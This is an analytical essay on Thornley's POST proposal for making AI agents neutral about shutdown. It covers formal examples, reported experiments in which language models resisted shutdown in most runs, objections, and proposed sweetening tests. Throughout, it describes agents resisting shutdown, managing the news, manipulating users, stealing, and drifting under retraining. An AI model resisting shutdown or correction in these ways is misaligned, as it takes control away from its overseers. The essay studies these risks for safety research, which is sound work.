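The rule against costly shifts is the step that most needs experimental testing. To support it, Thornley describes a robot that bribes a barista to hand it the right-hand cup of two identical coffees. Training would remove that habit because the bribe wastes the user's money. But the user may care whether shutdown comes early or late, and then training might reward a bribe. An agent could learn to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs in one kind of task and still pay for a longer run in another.

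### One choice, four agents

Suppose that an agent can allow shutdown, which gives a 0.9 chance of a short run and a 0.1 chance of a long one, or resist, which reverses the chances. Resisting costs 0.5 units of utility whichever length it gets. A tester then adds s to the payoff of a long run, under both options. For an agent that starts out valuing the two lengths equally and maximizes expected utility, resisting beats allowing by

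(0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × s − 0.5) − (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × s) = 0.8s − 0.5.

The table shows how often four agents resist.

| Agent | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 8 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit noise, complete preferences, τ = 1 | 38% | 57% | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |
| Exact indifference at s = 0, no errors | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| POST with Neutrality+, no errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| POST with Neutrality+ and logit noise, τ = 1 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

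The indifferent agent looks perfectly safe until the long run improves enough. Any sweetener would make it prefer a certain long run to a certain short one, but resisting carries a penalty, so the agent starts to resist only when the sweetener s is above 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If the penalty were close to zero, almost any sweetener would make it resist.

The POST agent compares the options one length at a time. Resisting leaves it 0.5 worse off whether the run is short or long. In a long run, it gets the sweetener whether or not it resists, so the value of s doesn't affect the comparison.

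Noise removes most of that protection. The noisy POST agent in the table averages its utilities over the lengths with fixed weights, which gives the same ranking as adding them, and finds resisting worse by 0.5. Logit noise then makes it resist with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38 percent. Over ten independent opportunities, it has a 99 percent chance of resisting at least once. To keep that chance below 1 percent, resisting would have to cost about 6.9 times the temperature. (Strictly, an agent that makes this mistake violates Neutrality on the behavioral definition, so its POST preferences are underlying ones that its choices carry out badly.)

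At s = 0, the two noisy agents resist equally often. As the long run improves, the agent with complete preferences resists more often, approaching certainty, while the POST agent keeps resisting at the same rate.

### Rewarding variety in whole runs

Adding a bonus for unpredictable behavior might look like an easy way to make an agent neutral about shutdown. It depends on what the developer counts. Suppose that an agent can stop in one way or continue in nine ways, all ten equally good, and that its bonus is τ times the entropy of its choice among the ten. The best policy gives each an equal probability, so the agent continues 90 percent of the time. In general,

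log-odds of continuing = ln(number of ways to continue / number of ways to stop) + (utility of continuing − utility of stopping)/τ.

The nine ways of continuing therefore have the same effect as adding 2.2τ to the value of staying on. If each is followed by nine more equally good choices, there are 81 ways to continue, and the agent, whose behavior is as varied as possible, stops only 1.2 percent of the time.

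This pull also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. In the four-agent example, suppose that τ = 1 and the two lengths are equally good, but a long run offers nine ways to continue. The agent expects an entropy bonus of 2.2 if it stays on, so resisting is better by 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.5 ≈ 1.26. It resists 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent without the bonus for later choices.

DReST, the training method that penalizes repeated run lengths, avoids this pull because it rewards variety only in run length. The agent that continues 90 percent of the time scores only 0.47 out of 1 on DReST's neutrality measure, even though its choice among the ten ways has maximum entropy. If training instead penalizes departures from a reference policy, the pull depends on how often that policy continues.

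### When a neutral agent still resists

Thornley's argument requires that allowing shutdown be at least as good as resisting it at every length, and he describes situations where it isn't. In one, an agent that wants paperclips happens to build its factory on top of the shutdown button. The agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown, but nobody can press the button. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

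Another agent might treat its own survival as evidence of its power. If it allows shutdown, it expects to make 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long run. If it resists, it expects none in a short run but 10 in a long run, because it reasons that it must be powerful if it resisted and survived. Neutrality doesn't apply, because allowing shutdown is better in a short run and resisting is better in a long one. Under Neutrality+, the agent prefers resisting, by 10 to 4, if both lengths count equally. Thornley replies that surviving after only a token effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort. In his example, this raises its chance of a long run from 0.1 to only 0.1001. His reply depends on the agent drawing the inference he expects.

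An agent can also commit itself in advance, a problem that Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of getting a long run worth $2 whatever it does. Otherwise, a short run would earn $2 and a long run $5, and the agent will probably get the short run. If it builds a robot that resists shutdown only in this second situation, a larger share of its long runs earn $5, so the average earnings of its long runs rise from $2.50 to $3.33. The short runs still earn $2. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so is free.

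Thornley shows that a cost of $1 deters the agent, but with equal weights, any cost above about $0.42 would. So an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ will sometimes pay a small amount to change its chances of shutdown, but only before it knows which situation it is in.

### Objections to the theorems and the cost of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that continuing may lead to disaster, so the agent may come to think shutdown is better. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind defying the request, which violates the theorem's premise that the agent doesn't care about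 tampering for its own sake.

Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence of resistance thin. He discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when it would interrupt their task. Telling them to comply lowered this to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. These models date from 2025, and the tasks were math problems, so the results show little about what current models would do when more is at stake.

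Thornley doubts that training could give agents a strong and general enough dislike of tampering. Resistance is much harder to define than the length of a run, because an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by pleasing its user isn't. He presents POST as a third line of defense, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting.

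Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't make a catastrophe likely, since they don't show that agents will ignore urgent requests. But POST is meant for agents that turn out not to care about those requests, and the theorems still apply to them. How much we should give up for that protection depends on how likely such agents are.

Thorstad thinks a POST agent gives up a lot by being neutral about how long its run lasts. He compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores the chance to make its run longer, even if it could collect far more coins that way.

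Thornley responds to a similar comparison, in which someone refuses to pay a shady character to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake only if that person would rather pay and keep the windshield than save the money and lose the windshield. The POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

An agent that doesn't resist shutdown may still leave its user unhappy. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it works honestly, it has a 99 percent chance of staying on and earning another $100. If it steals, that chance is 1 percent. However long the agent runs, stealing earns a dollar more, so a neutral agent steals, and the user's expected gain is $3 instead of $100. Thornley accepts this as a drawback. He proposes shutting the agent down, which it won't resist, and retraining it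 to count theft as a loss however long it runs.

Neutrality limits an agent less in other tasks. A neutral agent can invest, because it adds up its results across the possible trajectory lengths. Suppose it can earn $1 now or $3 later, and might shut down in between. Taking the dollar totals $2, since it gets $1 whether or not it shuts down early. Waiting totals $3, since it gets nothing if it shuts down early and $3 if it doesn't. A neutral agent can also protect itself from ordinary damage. If "shutdown" means receiving a particular signal, being wrecked by a car doesn't count as shutdown, so a neutral robot still has a reason to wait for traffic. Thorstad's objection is strongest for jobs where most of the value comes from staying on and the agent's own actions determine whether people let it stay on.

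### Whether POST would survive further training

A developer who had trained an agent to satisfy POST would probably keep training it for other things. If the new rewards are higher for longer runs, they will push the agent away from an even split between short and long runs. When training includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a formula gives the size of the shift. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between a short and a long run, the long run earns 1 unit more, and the penalty weight is 0.1. The log-odds of the long run rise by 10, so the fully trained agent chooses it 99.995 percent of the time. Because the agent already chooses long runs often, the training algorithm also has plenty of them to learn from.

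The retraining that Thornley recommends could cause this problem. If a developer trained the thieving agent to stop stealing by rewarding it for the user's total balance, the agent would learn that long runs earn more. To prevent this, the developer would have to score each run only against others of the same length, or keep penalizing repeated lengths throughout the retraining. The developer could check whether this had worked by measuring, before and after each round of training, which lengths the agent chooses and how much it will give up for a longer run.

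An agent might also change its own preferences. If it can follow a plan, it has one less reason to do so, because its preference gaps no longer put it at risk of losing money. But neutral agents violate another standard axiom, independence, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Neutral agents' preferences sometimes do reverse, for the same reason that these agents manage the news, and there are money pumps that exploit such reversals. Thornley replies that changing its preferences would be difficult for an agent and use up resources, and that a neutral agent would choose the method that used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. If it copied itself to get more work done, the copies would be neutral too.

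### A gap or a balanced tie

When describing how to set the common scale for different lengths, Thornley acknowledges that an agent could choose randomly because of either a tie or a gap in its preferences. That step requires a tie between two gambles, so he would train the agent to choose randomly between them and then to take a sweetened version of either one every time. POST instead requires the agent to keep splitting its choices evenly between runs of different lengths after one of the runs improves.

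DReST encourages this by training agents on many different coin values. But because it scores coins relative to the most available at each length, an agent could satisfy it by learning a complete preference for the largest *share* of the available coins. In every grid, that agent would rank a short run and a long run equally if each collected the most coins available at its length. If a tester sweetened the long run by raising the value of its only coin, the maximum for that length would rise by the same amount, and the agent would still rank the two runs equally.

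An agent that values shares and a POST agent behave differently when bad luck prevents them from getting all the coins available at one run length. Suppose that a short run will end with half the available coins and a long run with all of them. In the four-agent example, resisting raises the probability of a long run by 0.8, so an agent that values shares would give up as much as 0.4 of a share to resist, while a POST agent would give up nothing.

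### Which sweetening result would be evidence of safety

A sweetening test on guaranteed short and long runs checks one premise of Thornley's argument. If an agent chooses randomly between them, and keeps doing so however much either one improves, it probably has the preferential gap that POST requires. It may still sacrifice something to resist shutdown in practice, because it may not follow the rule against making sacrifices to shift probability between short and long runs. An agent could also fail the test and be safe, for example if it prefers long runs but always stops when asked.

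More direct evidence would come from options like those in the four-agent example, where both options allow some chance of every length and resisting leaves the agent slightly worse off at each. The tester should improve the long run equally under both options, because a POST agent is allowed to respond if the long run improves only when it resists. In the example, once resisting makes the long run more than 1 unit better, resisting has the higher total and Neutrality+ requires it. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences among same-length lotteries, so a tester shouldn't expect a gap there.

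The result is encouraging if the rate of resistance starts near zero and stays there as the long run gets better. A constant rate isn't enough, since the noisy POST agent resists 38 percent of the time at every sweetener. The tester should also reduce what the agent must give up to resist and make resisting more effective. An agent that won't give up 0.5 for an extra 0.8 chance of a long run has shown only that it values the longer run less than 0.625 above the shorter one. If it won't give up 0.01 for the same chance, the limit falls to 0.0125. If it never resists in 3,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent, which puts the chance of any resistance over ten opportunities below about 1 percent.

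The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained with DReST are still far from that standard at ordinary sampling settings. On average, the probability that a model gives something up for a better chance of a longer run is 0.30 for Qwen and 0.23 for Llama. Over ten scenarios drawn at random, the chance of doing so at least once is therefore 97 percent for Qwen and 93 percent for Llama. If each model always gave its most likely answer, those chances would be about 6 percent and zero.
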